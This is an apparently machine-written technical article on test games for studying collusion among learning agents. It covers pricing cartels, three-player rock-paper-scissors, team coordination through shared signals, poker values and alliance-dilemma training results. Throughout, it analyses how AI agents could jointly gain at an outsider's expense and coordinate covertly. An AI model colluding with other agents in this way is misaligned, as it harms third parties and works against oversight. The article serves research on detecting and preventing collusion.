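# Test games for studying collusion among reinforcement learning agents

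## Collusion among learning agents and what a test game must provide

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. When several such agents share an environment, some may settle into behaviour that raises their own rewards but harms someone else. Researchers call this collusion, after firms that fix prices or rig bids. In the best-known example, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating with one another.

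An outside observer of a real market rarely knows the sellers' costs or the code that sets their prices, so they have to estimate the size of any overcharge and can be even less sure of its cause. Test games avoid this problem because they are small, with a few players, a few possible moves, and payoffs that the researcher has chosen and can write out in full.

### How the agents learn

An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its next action from what it observes. When the same players repeat a game, each agent usually observes what everybody did in the last round or the last few, and this observation is the state. If agents remember one round, two sellers with two prices each can produce four states, and three players with three moves each can produce 27.

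Q-learning builds a policy from a table. The table has one entry, Q(s, a), for every state s and action a, and the entry estimates the total future reward from taking a in s and acting well afterwards. After each round the agent corrects the entry it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + δ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in that state. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward in the next round counts compared with the same reward now. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. For example, if an entry is 50, the agent earns 3, the best entry in the next state is 52, δ is 0.95 and α is 0.1, then the target is 3 + 0.95 × 52 = 52.4. The entry moves a tenth of the way there, to 50.24.

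An agent that always took the action with the highest entry would never discover that a neglected action had become better. Q-learning agents therefore explore by picking a random action with a small probability, which designers commonly lower as training goes on.

A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and returns an estimate for each action. Training adjusts the network's weights to move the estimate towards the same target as before, so experience in one state also changes the estimates for other states. This helps in games too large for a table, but it makes the finished policy harder to interpret because no single entry holds the estimate for a given state.

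For one agent in an environment with fixed rules, the table converges to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. This guarantee no longer holds with a second learner, because each agent is part of the other's environment and both keep changing. An entry that was accurate while the rival charged a low price may be badly wrong a thousand rounds later, and an agent that has mostly stopped exploring by then won't correct it.

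### Equilibria and local optima

In a zero-sum game, the players' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome. Matching pennies is the standard small example. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins a penny from the other if the coins match and loses a penny if they differ.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player gains by changing only its own. Consider two sellers who each charge a high or a low price. In *Package deal*, an article on cartels by the economics consultancy Oxera, a seller earns 3 per period while both charge the high price, 4 in the one period in which it undercuts the other, and 1 per period after that. The table uses these three figures and adds an assumed profit of 0 for the undercut seller. Each cell gives seller 1's profit first.

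| | Seller 2 charges high | Seller 2 charges low |
|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 charges high | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Seller 1 charges low | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, a seller earns more by charging the low price whatever the rival does (4 rather than 3 if the rival charges the high price, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival charges the low price), so the only equilibrium is for both to charge the low price. Each then earns 1, which is the game's competitive benchmark, the payoff each player would get if nobody colluded.

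A local optimum is a policy that no small change can improve, although a better policy exists. Suppose a lone seller would earn 2, 5, 3, 4 and 8 at prices of 1 to 5, and that it adjusts its price one step at a time. If it reaches price 2, it stays there because both neighbouring prices earn less, even though price 5 would earn more. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own policy, however large the change, so price 2 is not a Nash equilibrium. Training can stop at a local optimum or a Nash equilibrium, and both look like settled behaviour in a plot of prices over time.

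### Two definitions of collusion

Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, defined collusion by what the players end up with. Take a joint policy π, meaning one policy for each player, and write Uᵢ(π) for player i's expected discounted reward when everybody follows it. In the form in which Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, restate the definition, a joint policy π′ is weakly collusive relative to a baseline π, for colluders C against victims V, if and only if:

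1. C and V have no member in common, C has at least two members and V at least one;
2. Uⱼ(π′) > Uⱼ(π) for every colluder j in C;
3. Uᵢ(π′) < Uᵢ(π) for every victim i in V.

The joint policy π′ is strongly collusive if, in addition, both π and π′ are Nash equilibria of the game.

According to *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026), the usual idea of collusion includes a secret agreement and an intention to work together. Foxabbott and colleagues left the secret agreement out of their definition because the harm occurs with or without secrecy, and left out intention because they did not want to assume that artificial systems have intentions. Rose and colleagues object that this definition presupposes a known utility for every player, which is doubtful for a language model, and that it sorts players into fixed colluders and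 victims although roles can change during play. They also object that it omits communication, without which, they argue, agents are only coordinating. The objection about utilities matters little in a test game, because the designer wrote the rewards. The communication requirement is mild, because Rose and colleagues count observing another agent's past actions as communication, and agents in a repeated game observe little else.

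The strong form is harder to apply than the weak one. Zeng and Rudzicz study language models in fairly rich games and test only for weak collusion, because their agents need not play equilibria and checking whether they do would take an analysis that the paper does not include. In a game with eight outcomes, this check takes a page of arithmetic.

Economists usually mean something narrower by collusion. For Harrington, collusion lies in the firms' strategies, which reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for departing from it, and high prices are the result. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, formalize this with the simple penal code, a construction from the theory of repeated games. The players follow an agreed path of play. If one player alone departs from it, all players switch to a path that punishes that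 player. The same rule applies to departures from a punishment path. The code is self-enforcing if, at every point, no player's gain from deviating exceeds the loss from the punishment that follows.

In the two-price game, undercutting gains a seller 1 now (4 instead of 3). If the rival responds by charging the low price forever, the undercutter loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3), which is worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today. This loss is at least as large as the gain when δ is at least 1/3. A milder punishment, with one round of low prices and then a return to the high price, reduces the undercutter's discounted payoff by 2δ, so it works when δ is at least 1/2. The programs that Calvano and colleagues trained also punished for a limited time and then gradually returned to cooperation.

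Suppose two trained sellers charge the high price in every round, whatever happened before. Each once recorded a poor result for the low price, when the other was also charging it, and exploration ended before either tried it again. If the buyers count as a third player, the sellers are weakly collusive, because both sellers gain relative to the benchmark and the buyers lose by paying more than under competition. The sellers do not meet the economic definition or the strong form, because policies that ignore history cannot punish undercutting. Either seller could undercut and collect 4 in every round instead of 3. Their high prices result from a learning mistake that happens to benefit them, but they cannot be distinguished from a cartel by payoffs alone.

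The strong form and the economic definition do not always agree. In one game, three players each show heads or tails. If all three match, everyone gets 0; otherwise the player who differs from the other two collects 1 from each of them. When all three toss fair coins, each expects 0 and none can do better by changing alone. Now suppose player A always shows heads and B always shows tails, while C goes on tossing. C matches one of them in every round and loses 1, whatever it shows, while A and B average ½ each. If A switched to tails, its average would fall to −½, and the same holds for B if it switched to heads. This is therefore also a Nash equilibrium, and A and B are strongly collusive against C relative to the coin-tossing baseline, even though no player uses memory or threats. Harrington's definition fits markets, where a colluding firm can always gain by undercutting. Here neither A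 nor B can gain by deviating, so there is nothing for a punishment to deter.

Two players with no third party around them can also use threats to enforce a bargain that leaves nobody worse off. Sivachandran and Paleja exclude such cases by counting agents as colluding only if a penal code sustains the outcome and a third party's welfare is lower than at the Nash equilibrium.

How often learned policies contain punishments is unsettled. Sivachandran and Paleja assume in their model that policies do contain them, and the behaviour that Calvano and colleagues observed supports this assumption. However, *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) reports no evidence of credible threats among the pairs of pretrained policies it examined, and suggests that realistic collusion may not depend on them. Under the economic definition, high prices sustained without such threats would not count as collusion.

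*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) distinguishes explicit collusion, which works through secret meetings, written agreements or other communication, from tacit collusion, in which firms observe and match each other's moves without communicating directly. The difference matters a great deal in law because, as Harrington points out, pricing programs that never communicate leave no agreement to prosecute. It matters less for the stability of the collusion, because courts do not enforce cartel contracts and even a signed agreement has to be, in Oxera's term, self-enforcing. Most test games give the agents no channel for messages, so any collusion that arises in them is tacit.

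### Requirements for a clean test

Two-player zero-sum games such as matching pennies, the most heavily studied small games, are useless for studying collusion. Their payoffs sum to zero in every outcome, so with a common discount factor, the players' expected rewards sum to zero under every joint policy. Whatever one player gains in moving from π to π′, the other loses, so the two can't both gain, as colluders must. There is also no third player to be the victim.

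In a three-player zero-sum game, two players, the colluding pair, can gain together, and their combined gain equals the loss of the third, the outsider. A two-seller pricing game can also be used because it is not zero-sum between the sellers. Both sellers can gain while the buyers lose, and the buyers are represented in the payoffs but make no moves.

The definitions yield six requirements.

1. The researcher must know the competitive benchmark. Weak collusion exists only relative to a baseline, and a badly chosen baseline can create it or hide it. In the two-price game the benchmark follows from the table. In the heads-or-tails game it is partly a choice, because both (0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, −1) are equilibrium payoffs. The even split is the natural pick, as nothing in the rules singles out a pair.

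2. The gain from full collusion must also be known in advance, or a negative result is ambiguous: perhaps the agents failed to collude, or perhaps there was nothing to win. With both ends fixed, researchers can report a collusion index, the share of the distance from competitive profit (0) to full-cartel profit (1) that the agents reach. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024) adds a warning about averages. Two agents whose individual shares are 0.1 and 0.1, or 0 and 0.2, or −0.1 and 0.3, all average 0.1. Only the first pair could be weakly collusive, since every colluder must gain.

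3. Somebody identifiable must lose. Without a loser, the same measurements would describe ordinary cooperation.

4. The actions must be few enough to list every outcome. Three players with two moves have 8 outcomes, and three-player rock-paper-scissors has 27. The list makes it possible to verify an equilibrium instead of assuming one. Memory enlarges the problem quickly: a player with three moves who remembers one round of a three-player game has 3²⁷ deterministic policies, about 7.6 trillion. But against two fixed opponents the best reply is still easy to compute, because it involves only 27 states and 81 table entries.

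5. In one condition the designer builds collusion in, for instance by rewarding each seller with the pair's joint profit. Another way is to give two players a shared signal, information that both of them see and the outsider does not, which lets them match their random choices. A measure that stays flat in this condition cannot detect collusion, and its silence elsewhere means nothing.

6. In another condition collusion is impossible, so that whatever the measure still registers there is error.

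The last requirement is the hardest to meet because what makes collusion impossible depends on how collusion is defined. In the two-price game, no punishment is severe enough to sustain the high price when δ is below 1/3, and removing the agents' memory makes punishment impossible at any δ. Either condition rules out economic collusion, but weak collusion can still occur because two agents that learn poorly may get stuck at the high price. How often they do measures how much apparent collusion poor learning can produce.

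Another kind of control keeps the game and changes the learner. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, identify a broad class of learning methods that provably do not collude in pricing markets like the one Calvano and colleagues used. A move is dominated if some other single move does better whatever the rivals do. In any game, when all the players are such agents, they learn to almost never play the moves that are eliminated by repeatedly removing dominated ones. The high price in the two-price game is eliminated this way, so these agents end up at the competitive benchmark. In the heads-or-tails game neither move is dominated, so the guarantee rules nothing out. A learner that prevents collusion in pricing may therefore fail to prevent it in a three-player zero-sum game, where the designer has to block the pair's gain through the payoffs or the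 choice of opponents.

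## What the payoffs of three-player rock-paper-scissors show before training

Three-player rock-paper-scissors is small enough that its payoffs alone determine the competitive benchmark and the most a pair can gain by colluding. *Winning at Any Cost* (Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues, 2021) used the game as a simplified market and trained deep Q-networks to play it in episodes of 300 rounds. All three players move at once. Paper beats rock, rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper. The table gives the players' payoffs. All later figures for this game are calculated from these payoffs and are not training results.

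| Outcome | Example | Cases out of 27 | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All moves equal | rock, rock, rock | 3 | 0 each |
| All moves different | rock, paper, scissors | 6 | 0 each |
| One move beats two | paper, rock, rock | 9 | +2 to the winner, −1 to each loser |
| Two moves beat one | paper, paper, rock | 9 | +½ to each winner, −1 to the loser |

The payoffs in every row add up to zero, so the three players can never all gain, but two can gain if the third loses. For example, if A and B play paper while C plays rock, A and B gain ½ each and C loses 1.

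Every payoff in the table follows from one rule, which makes the later calculations easier. A player scores 1 for each rival it beats, loses ½ for each rival that beats it, and loses another ½ if its two rivals play different moves. Only the first two parts depend on the player's own move.

### Every equilibrium is random

Suppose player 1 always plays rock. Player 2 then faces these payoffs:

| Player 2's move | Player 3 plays rock | Player 3 plays paper | Player 3 plays scissors |
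|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +½ |
| Paper | +2 | +½ | 0 |
| Scissors | −1 | 0 | −1 |

When player 1 always plays rock, paper does better than scissors for player 2 in every column, so player 2 never plays scissors. Player 3 is in the same position and never plays scissors either, which removes the last column. In the two remaining columns, paper also does better than rock, so players 2 and 3 both play paper. But player 1 then loses 1 with rock and could win 2 by switching to scissors, so it would not keep playing rock. The rules treat the three moves alike, so the same argument applies to a player who always plays paper or always plays scissors. Each player must therefore randomise in every equilibrium of a single round.

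If all three players choose each move with probability 1/3, every move earns 0 on average and nobody can gain by changing. This is the only equilibrium. A player that uses all three moves must expect the same payoff from each, which happens only when its two rivals' probabilities for each move add up to 2/3. If that holds for every pair of rivals, every player's probabilities are 1/3. If any player leaves out a move, there is no equilibrium.

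The competitive benchmark is therefore 0 for each player, and unlike in the heads-or-tails game, the researcher doesn't have to choose among several equilibria. Strong collusion is impossible in a single round because it needs a second equilibrium. It would require repetition and memory, or a signal that the outsider cannot see.

A Q-learning agent with exploration switched off plays a fixed move in each state, so it cannot play the one-round equilibrium directly. At best, it can vary its moves with the history of play in a pattern its rivals fail to predict.

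### What a pair gains with a shared signal

Let m be the probability that the two members of a pair make the same move, and let the outsider play at random. The outsider beats each rival a third of the time and loses to each a third of the time, which is worth (1 − ½)/3 = 1/6 per rival, or 1/3 in total. It also loses ½ whenever the pair's moves differ, which happens with probability 1 − m. Its expected payoff per round is

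1/3 − (1 − m)/2 = m/2 − 1/6.

This is +1/3 if the pair always match, 0 if they play independently at random (m = 1/3), and −1/6 if they never match.

Schlechtinger and colleagues remark that the third player's expected reward is negative if the other two avoid choosing the same action. This is true if the third player chooses at random, but not in general. For example, if one member of the pair always plays rock and the other always plays paper, they take 50 points from a random third player in 300 rounds. The third player gets −1 with rock, 0 with scissors and +½ with paper, so once it learns to play paper, the pair loses 150 points per 300 rounds. A high score against a random third player is therefore weak evidence of effective collusion.

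To be safe against an outsider that learns, the pair must avoid matching and be unpredictable. A shared signal makes this possible by picking one of the six ordered combinations of different moves with equal probability. Suppose the outsider plays rock. One third of the time the pair plays rock and paper, and the outsider gets −1. One third of the time it plays rock and scissors, and the outsider gets +½. Otherwise it plays paper and scissors, and the outsider gets 0. The outsider's average is −1/6, and by symmetry it is the same if the outsider plays paper or scissors. So the pair gains an average of exactly 1/6 per round whatever the outsider does, or 50 points in 300 rounds. It cannot secure more, because an outsider playing at random loses at most 1/6 per round on average.

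When the signal uses all six ordered pairs, each member gains 1/12 per round whatever the outsider does. If it uses only the three pairs in which B's move beats A's, the joint gain is still 1/6, but B gains 5/6 and A loses 2/3. This is not even weak collusion, because A loses.

The signal can be as small as one coin toss. On heads, A plays rock and B plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. On tails, A plays paper and B plays rock with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. Each combination of two different moves again comes up a third of the time, so the pair secures 1/6. A private one-way message also works. A picks a move at random and shows it to B, who picks between the other two with equal probability.

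### What a pair gains without one

Without a shared signal, the members' random choices are independent, but they can still gain by agreeing beforehand on a different mix for each member. For example, A could play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities (2/3, 0, 1/3) while B uses (0, 2/3, 1/3). The table shows what the outsider gets from each of the four possible combinations of their moves.

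| A's move, B's move | Probability | Outsider plays rock | Outsider plays paper | Outsider plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper | 4/9 | −1 | +½ | 0 |
| Rock, scissors | 2/9 | +½ | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors, paper | 2/9 | 0 | −1 | +½ |
| Scissors, scissors | 1/9 | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| Average | | −1/9 | −1/9 | −1/9 |

The pair secures 1/9 per round, about 33 points in 300 rounds, and no other independent mixes secure more. A random outsider gets m/2 − 1/6 per round, where m is the probability that the pair play the same move, so a pair that wants more than 1/9 must match less than 1/9 of the time. Call a pair balanced if its two probabilities for each move add up to 2/3. Then m equals 2/3 minus the sum of the squares of A's probabilities. No probability can exceed 2/3, so the largest possible sum is 4/9 + 1/9, and the smallest possible m is 1/9. An unbalanced pair can match less often,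 but the outsider can then beat random play by favouring one move. Checking the cases shows that the outsider always gains at least as much from this as the pair gains by matching less often. In an extreme case, A always plays rock. The pair can then avoid matching altogether, but even with B's best mix (paper a quarter of the time, scissors otherwise), it loses 1/8 per round.

The guarantee of 1/9 applies to the pair's combined payoff. If the outsider always plays rock, A loses 4/9 per round and B gains 5/9; if it always plays scissors, these figures swap. So the outsider cannot reduce the pair's total, but it can choose which member gains and which loses. It cannot make this choice when the pair uses the six-pair signal.

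The difference between 1/9 and 1/6 can help explain a pair's earnings in repeated play. When all three players see the same history, it gives the pair no private information. The pair's remaining random choices in each round are independent, so an outsider that knows both policies and responds well holds the pair to an average of 1/9 point per round. If a pair keeps earning clearly more than 33 points per 300 rounds, either it has a private source of coordination or the outsider is responding poorly, for example because it has failed to learn how the pair's moves depend on the public history.

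### The temptation inside the pair

Suppose now that each member cares only about its own reward, not the pair's joint gain. The signal privately gives each member its own move, and the outsider plays at random. A member told to play rock knows that its partner will play paper or scissors with equal probability. Rock beats scissors but loses to paper, while scissors beats paper and ties with scissors, so scissors is the better move. If A always cheats in this way while B obeys, A's average reward rises from 1/12 to 1/3 per round and B's falls to −5/12, so the pair together loses an average of 1/12 per round.

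The mixes that secure 1/9 have the same weakness. Against a random outsider, A averages 1/18 if it keeps to its mix and 1/2 if it always plays scissors. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo et al., 2020) studies temptations like this one, which it calls alliance dilemmas.

The figures 1/6 and 1/9 are what a pair can secure if something keeps the two agents cooperating, such as a joint reward or punishment in later rounds. Two agents with separate rewards won't necessarily find these policies or keep to them.

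### A team against one opponent

Game theorists usually set this problem of temptation aside by assuming that the members of a team have identical payoffs. von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, studied a team of this kind against a single opponent. Write U for the team's expected payoff, x₁ and x₂ for the members' independent mixes, and y for the opponent's. The team looks for the mixes that achieve

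max over x₁ and x₂ of [ min over y of U(x₁, x₂, y) ].

These mixes give the team the highest payoff it can guarantee when its members randomise separately. In rock-paper-scissors that payoff is 1/9.

*The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games* (Schulman and Vazirani, 2019) describes von Stengel and Koller's main result as showing that any such team strategy can be completed to a Nash equilibrium, called a *team-maxmin equilibrium*, by a suitable mix for the opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, if the outsider plays at random, A can raise the pair's payoff from 1/9 to 1/6 by always playing rock, so the original mixes are not in equilibrium. If the outsider instead plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 16/63, 25/63 and 22/63, neither member can raise the joint payoff by changing alone. The outsider loses 1/9 whatever it plays, so it has no reason to change either.

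According to *Team–maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016), a team-maxmin equilibrium always exists and is unique except in degenerate cases. *On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) extended the existence result to certain games with infinitely many strategies. Rock-paper-scissors is one of those degenerate cases. The pair can share any of the three moves and assign the other two in either order, which gives six equally good pairs of mixes, and the members have to settle on one pair before play. If both use (2/3, 0, 1/3), an outsider that plays paper takes 7/9 from them per round.

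Planning before play can go further than a choice of separate mixes. Farina, Celli and colleagues (2018), in *Ex ante coordination and collusion in zero-sum multi-player extensive-form games*, study teams that can agree on tactics beforehand but cannot communicate during the game, except through actions that everyone sees. Before the game, the team draws up a list of joint plans, each of which specifies what both members do in every situation. A coordination device then draws one plan at random, and both members follow it. The opponent may know the list and the probabilities but does not see the draw. The team now chooses a probability distribution μ over joint plans and looks for

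max over μ of [ min over y of U(μ, y) ].

This is the general form of the shared signal. Its solution is a team-maxmin equilibrium with coordination device. The team can never do worse with the device than without it, because independent mixes are a special case of μ.

Farina and colleagues give a small example in which the device doubles the average payoff the team can guarantee. The opponent chooses left or right, member 1 chooses A or B, and member 2 chooses C or D, none of them seeing the others' choices. The team collects 2 if the members play A and C against left, or B and D against right, and 0 otherwise. If the members toss a fair coin and play A and C on heads and B and D on tails, their expected payoff is 1 whatever the opponent does. If they choose independently, they can guarantee an average of only ½. They do this by each mixing evenly, which makes each winning pair come up a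 quarter of the time.

Schulman and Vazirani define the *defensive gap* as the loss from having no joint source of randomness, divided by the largest payoff in the game. In rock-paper-scissors the loss is 1/6 − 1/9 = 1/18 and the largest payoff is 2, so the gap is 1/36. Their general upper bound for a pair with three moves each and this game's value is 13/18, so joint randomness could be worth much more in other games of the same size.

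The gap also makes the order of commitment matter, which it never does in a two-player zero-sum game. If the outsider must fix its mix first, its best choice is to play at random, and the pair then gets 1/6 by playing rock and paper. If the pair must fix independent mixes first, it can guarantee itself only 1/9. Learning agents do not commit, so a pair without a signal may get more than 1/9 for a while just by adapting faster than the outsider.

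In rock-paper-scissors, finding the pair's best joint distribution is a small linear programme with nine joint moves for the pair and three moves for the outsider. Finding the best independent mixes is harder in general because the members' probabilities multiply, which makes the problem non-convex, so a search can stop at a local optimum. Finding the best joint distribution also becomes hard once players have private information and move in turn. Farina and colleagues note that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on all large games, and that even a good approximation is hard to compute.

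### Values for small poker games

Researchers have solved some small poker games exactly. In three-player Kuhn poker, each player puts one chip into the pot and receives one private card. The players then take turns to check or bet one more chip, and after a bet the others must call or fold. The highest card among the players who have not folded wins. Leduc poker is larger. It has two rounds of betting, with a face-up card dealt between them, and a player whose private card matches that card wins.

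In *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games*, Farina, Celli and colleagues (2020) computed what a pair can secure in these games with a coordination device. The table gives the pair's joint expected payoff in chips per hand. The figure in brackets is the most the pair can secure when one member follows a fixed plan and only the other randomises, which requires no shared signal.

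| Game | Opponent acts first | Opponent acts second | Opponent acts third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, 3 ranks | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Kuhn, 4 ranks | 0.0379 (0.0208) | 0.0265 (0.0018) | −0.0417 (−0.0417) |
| Kuhn, 12 ranks | 0.0664 (0.0470) | 0.0380 (0.0128) | −0.0140 (−0.0227) |
| Leduc, 3 ranks, 1 raise | 0.2765 (0.1453) | 0.3450 (0.2107) | 0.2926 (0.1840) |
| Leduc, 2 ranks, 2 raises | 0.8359 (0.2449) | 0.9709 (0.2101) | 0.8359 (0.2449) |

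The negative entries come from the advantage of acting last, not from collusion. A poker player who acts last has seen what the others did, and in these Kuhn games the best joint plan cannot fully make up for that. Since the seats are unequal, 0 is not the right benchmark for any one of them, but it is the right benchmark for an average over seats. If all three players use the same policies and take each seat equally often, each averages 0, so the mean of a row is the gain that a coordinated pair can secure over that baseline. The calculated gain is about 0.008 chips per hand in four-rank Kuhn poker, 0.030 with twelve ranks, and 0.305 in three-rank Leduc poker with one raise.

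In three-rank Kuhn poker the mean is exactly 0, so a pair can secure nothing by colluding against a capable opponent. The absence of collusion in a training run on this game is therefore not evidence about whether the agents would collude elsewhere. The four-rank game is only slightly better, because a gain of 0.008 chips is hard to detect amid the random variation of the cards. A pair can gain more in Leduc poker, but even its three-rank version has 4,500 possible endings, compared with 27 outcomes for a round of rock-paper-scissors.

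The figures in brackets show another difference from rock-paper-scissors, where a pair with one predictable member loses. In poker, a member with a fixed plan still acts on a private card, so the opponent cannot tell what it will do. A shared signal can still add a lot, and in the four-rank game with the opponent second, it raises the secured payoff from 0.0018 to at most 0.0265. Members who both randomise independently might get part of that increase without a signal, so the increase is an upper limit on what the signal contributes. The signal can again be very simple, as Farina and colleagues (2020) reached the full 0.0265 with a random choice among three joint plans.

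## Training runs in three-player contests where alliances pay

Two agents with separate rewards have to discover an alliance during training and then resist the temptation to betray it. Hughes and colleagues tested independent learners in some of the smallest possible three-player games, and the learners failed to do this. The learners formed alliances only after the researchers gave them a way to make enforceable deals.

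### A family of games with two moves

Three players each choose move 0 or move 1 at the same time. If all three choose the same move, each gets 1/3. Otherwise, the player whose move differs from the other two gets p if it chose 1 and q if it chose 0, and the other two share the rest equally. Both p and q lie between 0 and 1. The payoffs always add up to 1, so subtracting 1/3 from each makes the game zero-sum without changing anyone's incentives. The competitive benchmark is an equal share of 1/3.

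Now suppose that one player never changes its policy. Hughes and colleagues call this player stubborn. The other two face a two-player game in which both can gain, because the stubborn player can lose. Let R be the payoff to each when both cooperate and P the payoff to each when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a social dilemma if

R > P, R > S, and either T > R or P > S.

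When T > R, a player may defect out of greed, because it earns more by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating. When P > S, it may defect out of fear that the other player will defect. An alliance dilemma is a social dilemma between two players in a larger zero-sum game when everyone else's policies are fixed. It is strict if 2R > T + S also holds, meaning the pair earns more by cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other.

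To find out how common these dilemmas are, Hughes and colleagues drew 1,000 random combinations of p and q. For each game they tried 11 policies for the stubborn player, varying its probability of choosing 0 in steps of 0.1. They found a dilemma in 54% of the games and a strict one in 12%. (Their wording makes the 12% a share of the games with a dilemma, but the payoffs only fit a share of all games.)

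The payoffs explain both figures. If p and q are both above 1/3, the odd one out gets more than an equal share, so each ally has a reason to defect and become the odd one out. If both are below 1/3, an ally whose partner defects becomes the odd one out and gets less than an equal share, and the dilemma is strict. If one is above 1/3 and the other below, no policy the stubborn player adopts creates a dilemma. When p and q are uniformly random, the first case has probability 4/9 and the second 1/9, so about 56% of games should contain a dilemma and 11% a strict one.

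### Matching and Odd One Out

Two games in this family are easy to play. In Matching (p = q = 0), the odd one out gets nothing and the other two players get 1/2 each. In Odd One Out (p = q = 1), the odd one out takes everything. The main text of Hughes and colleagues' paper gives other values of p and q for these games, but only the values given here fit the paper's payoff table. Odd One Out is the earlier heads-or-tails game on a different scale.

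The table shows what one ally earns when the stubborn player always makes the same move. "Copy" means making that move, and "differ" means making the other one.

| Own move | Partner's move | Matching | Odd One Out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Copy | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Copy | Differ | 1/2 | 0 |
| Differ | Copy | 0 | 1 |
| Differ | Differ | 1/2 | 0 |

Hughes and colleagues trained the pair with policy gradients. Unlike Q-learning, a policy gradient method stores the probability of each action and repeatedly adjusts it slightly to raise expected reward.

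In Matching, the two learners do best if both differ from the stubborn player, which earns them 1/2 each. If one learner differs with probability y, the other expects y/2 from differing and y/2 + (1 − y)/3 from copying the stubborn player. Copying is better by (1 − y)/3, so every learning step moves each learner towards copying unless its partner is certain to differ. Hughes and colleagues found that from any starting point except the perfect alliance, both learners ended up copying the stubborn player and earning 1/3 each.

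In Odd One Out, cooperating means copying. If both allies copy with probability m, independently of each other, their joint payoff is

(2/3)m² + 2m(1 − m),

which is largest at m = 3/4 and gives them 3/8 each. They could earn 1/2 each by taking turns at being the odd one out, but they would have to agree on whose turn it is. Learning leads away from both arrangements. If the partner copies with probability y, differing pays y and copying pays only y/3, so each learner copies less and less. In the end neither copies and both earn nothing, while the stubborn player takes the whole payoff in every round. The pair would have done better by always copying. Hughes and colleagues also found that small differences in starting point or learning rate led to very different paths.

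The paper's appendix analyses Odd One Out with three learners and no stubborn player. Each learner shifts towards the move that its two rivals use less. The learners are in equilibrium when each chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, but this equilibrium is unstable. Any disturbance sends one player towards always choosing 0 and another towards always choosing 1, and the third then settles on one of the two moves. The two players who choose the same move get nothing, and the other player gets everything. This outcome is very unequal, but it is not collusion, because only one player gains.

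*Colosseum RL* (Shmakov, Lanier and colleagues, 2019), a collection of many-player test games, includes a version of rock-paper-scissors with a similar rule. A player wins if the other two make the same move and the player makes a different one. Otherwise, the round is a tie. Unlike in the version analysed earlier, two allies can never win the same round, so they too would have to take turns.

### The role of the stubborn player

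Allies in Matching can earn 1/2 each only if the outsider never adapts. An outsider that learned would choose the same move as the allies, and all three players would again earn 1/3. Calculation from the payoffs shows that two allies who randomise independently cannot guarantee themselves more than 1/3 each against a capable outsider. If they instead share a signal, using one coin toss to pick the same move for both, the outsider guesses right half the time and averages 1/6, which leaves 5/12 for each ally. Independent learners that fail to collude in Matching against a learning outsider may therefore have had nothing to gain by colluding.

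Shmakov and colleagues describe a similar case in three-player Kuhn poker, an equilibrium in which the first two players lose money to the third. Neither can improve by changing strategy alone, but both could make money by changing together. However, the earlier values for four-rank Kuhn poker show that even a coordinated pair loses on average to a capable opponent in third position, so the pair can profit from the joint change only if the third player does not respond well to it.

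The stubborn player's predictability also creates the dilemma. If it tosses a fair coin in Matching, the allies get 5/12 each on average when they make the same move, whichever move that is, and 1/4 each when they don't. They only have to coordinate, and neither gains by defecting. Hughes and colleagues likewise found that dilemmas became more common in their sampled games as the stubborn player's policy became more deterministic.

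### Gifting

The Gifting game extends the problem over many moves. Each of three players starts with five chips of its own colour. On its turn, a player must either give one of these chips to another player or discard it. After 15 turns, the player with the most chips, counting all colours, wins a payoff of 1, and players who tie for first place share it.

If everyone always discards, all three finish with no chips and get 1/3 each. Nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, because a gift helps only the player who receives it. Two players who exchange chips get 1/2 each and leave the third with nothing. But trading is risky, because if a player gives away one chip and everyone discards the rest, the recipient wins the whole payoff and the giver gets 0.

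Hughes and colleagues trained three independent agents on this game, each a neural network with a memory of earlier turns. They used advantage actor-critic, a policy gradient method that compares the reward an agent receives with the reward it expected. On average over ten training runs, the agents at first discarded some chips and gave others away at random, but giving soon fell to zero and the games ended in three-way draws.

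They then replaced one of the learners with a simple program that copied player 0's behaviour and so returned its gifts. Player 0 now learned to give, and the two shared the payoff. The other learner first learned to discard, but its choices began to vary at random once they no longer affected its reward.

The result with the copying partner shows that the network and the training method could both handle trading. A learner gained by giving when its partner was reliable, but it never found a reliable partner among other learners. The agents therefore failed to collude in the first experiment because of how they learned together, not because they avoided harming the third player. Each agent had still optimised individually, since always discarding is a best reply to others who always discard.

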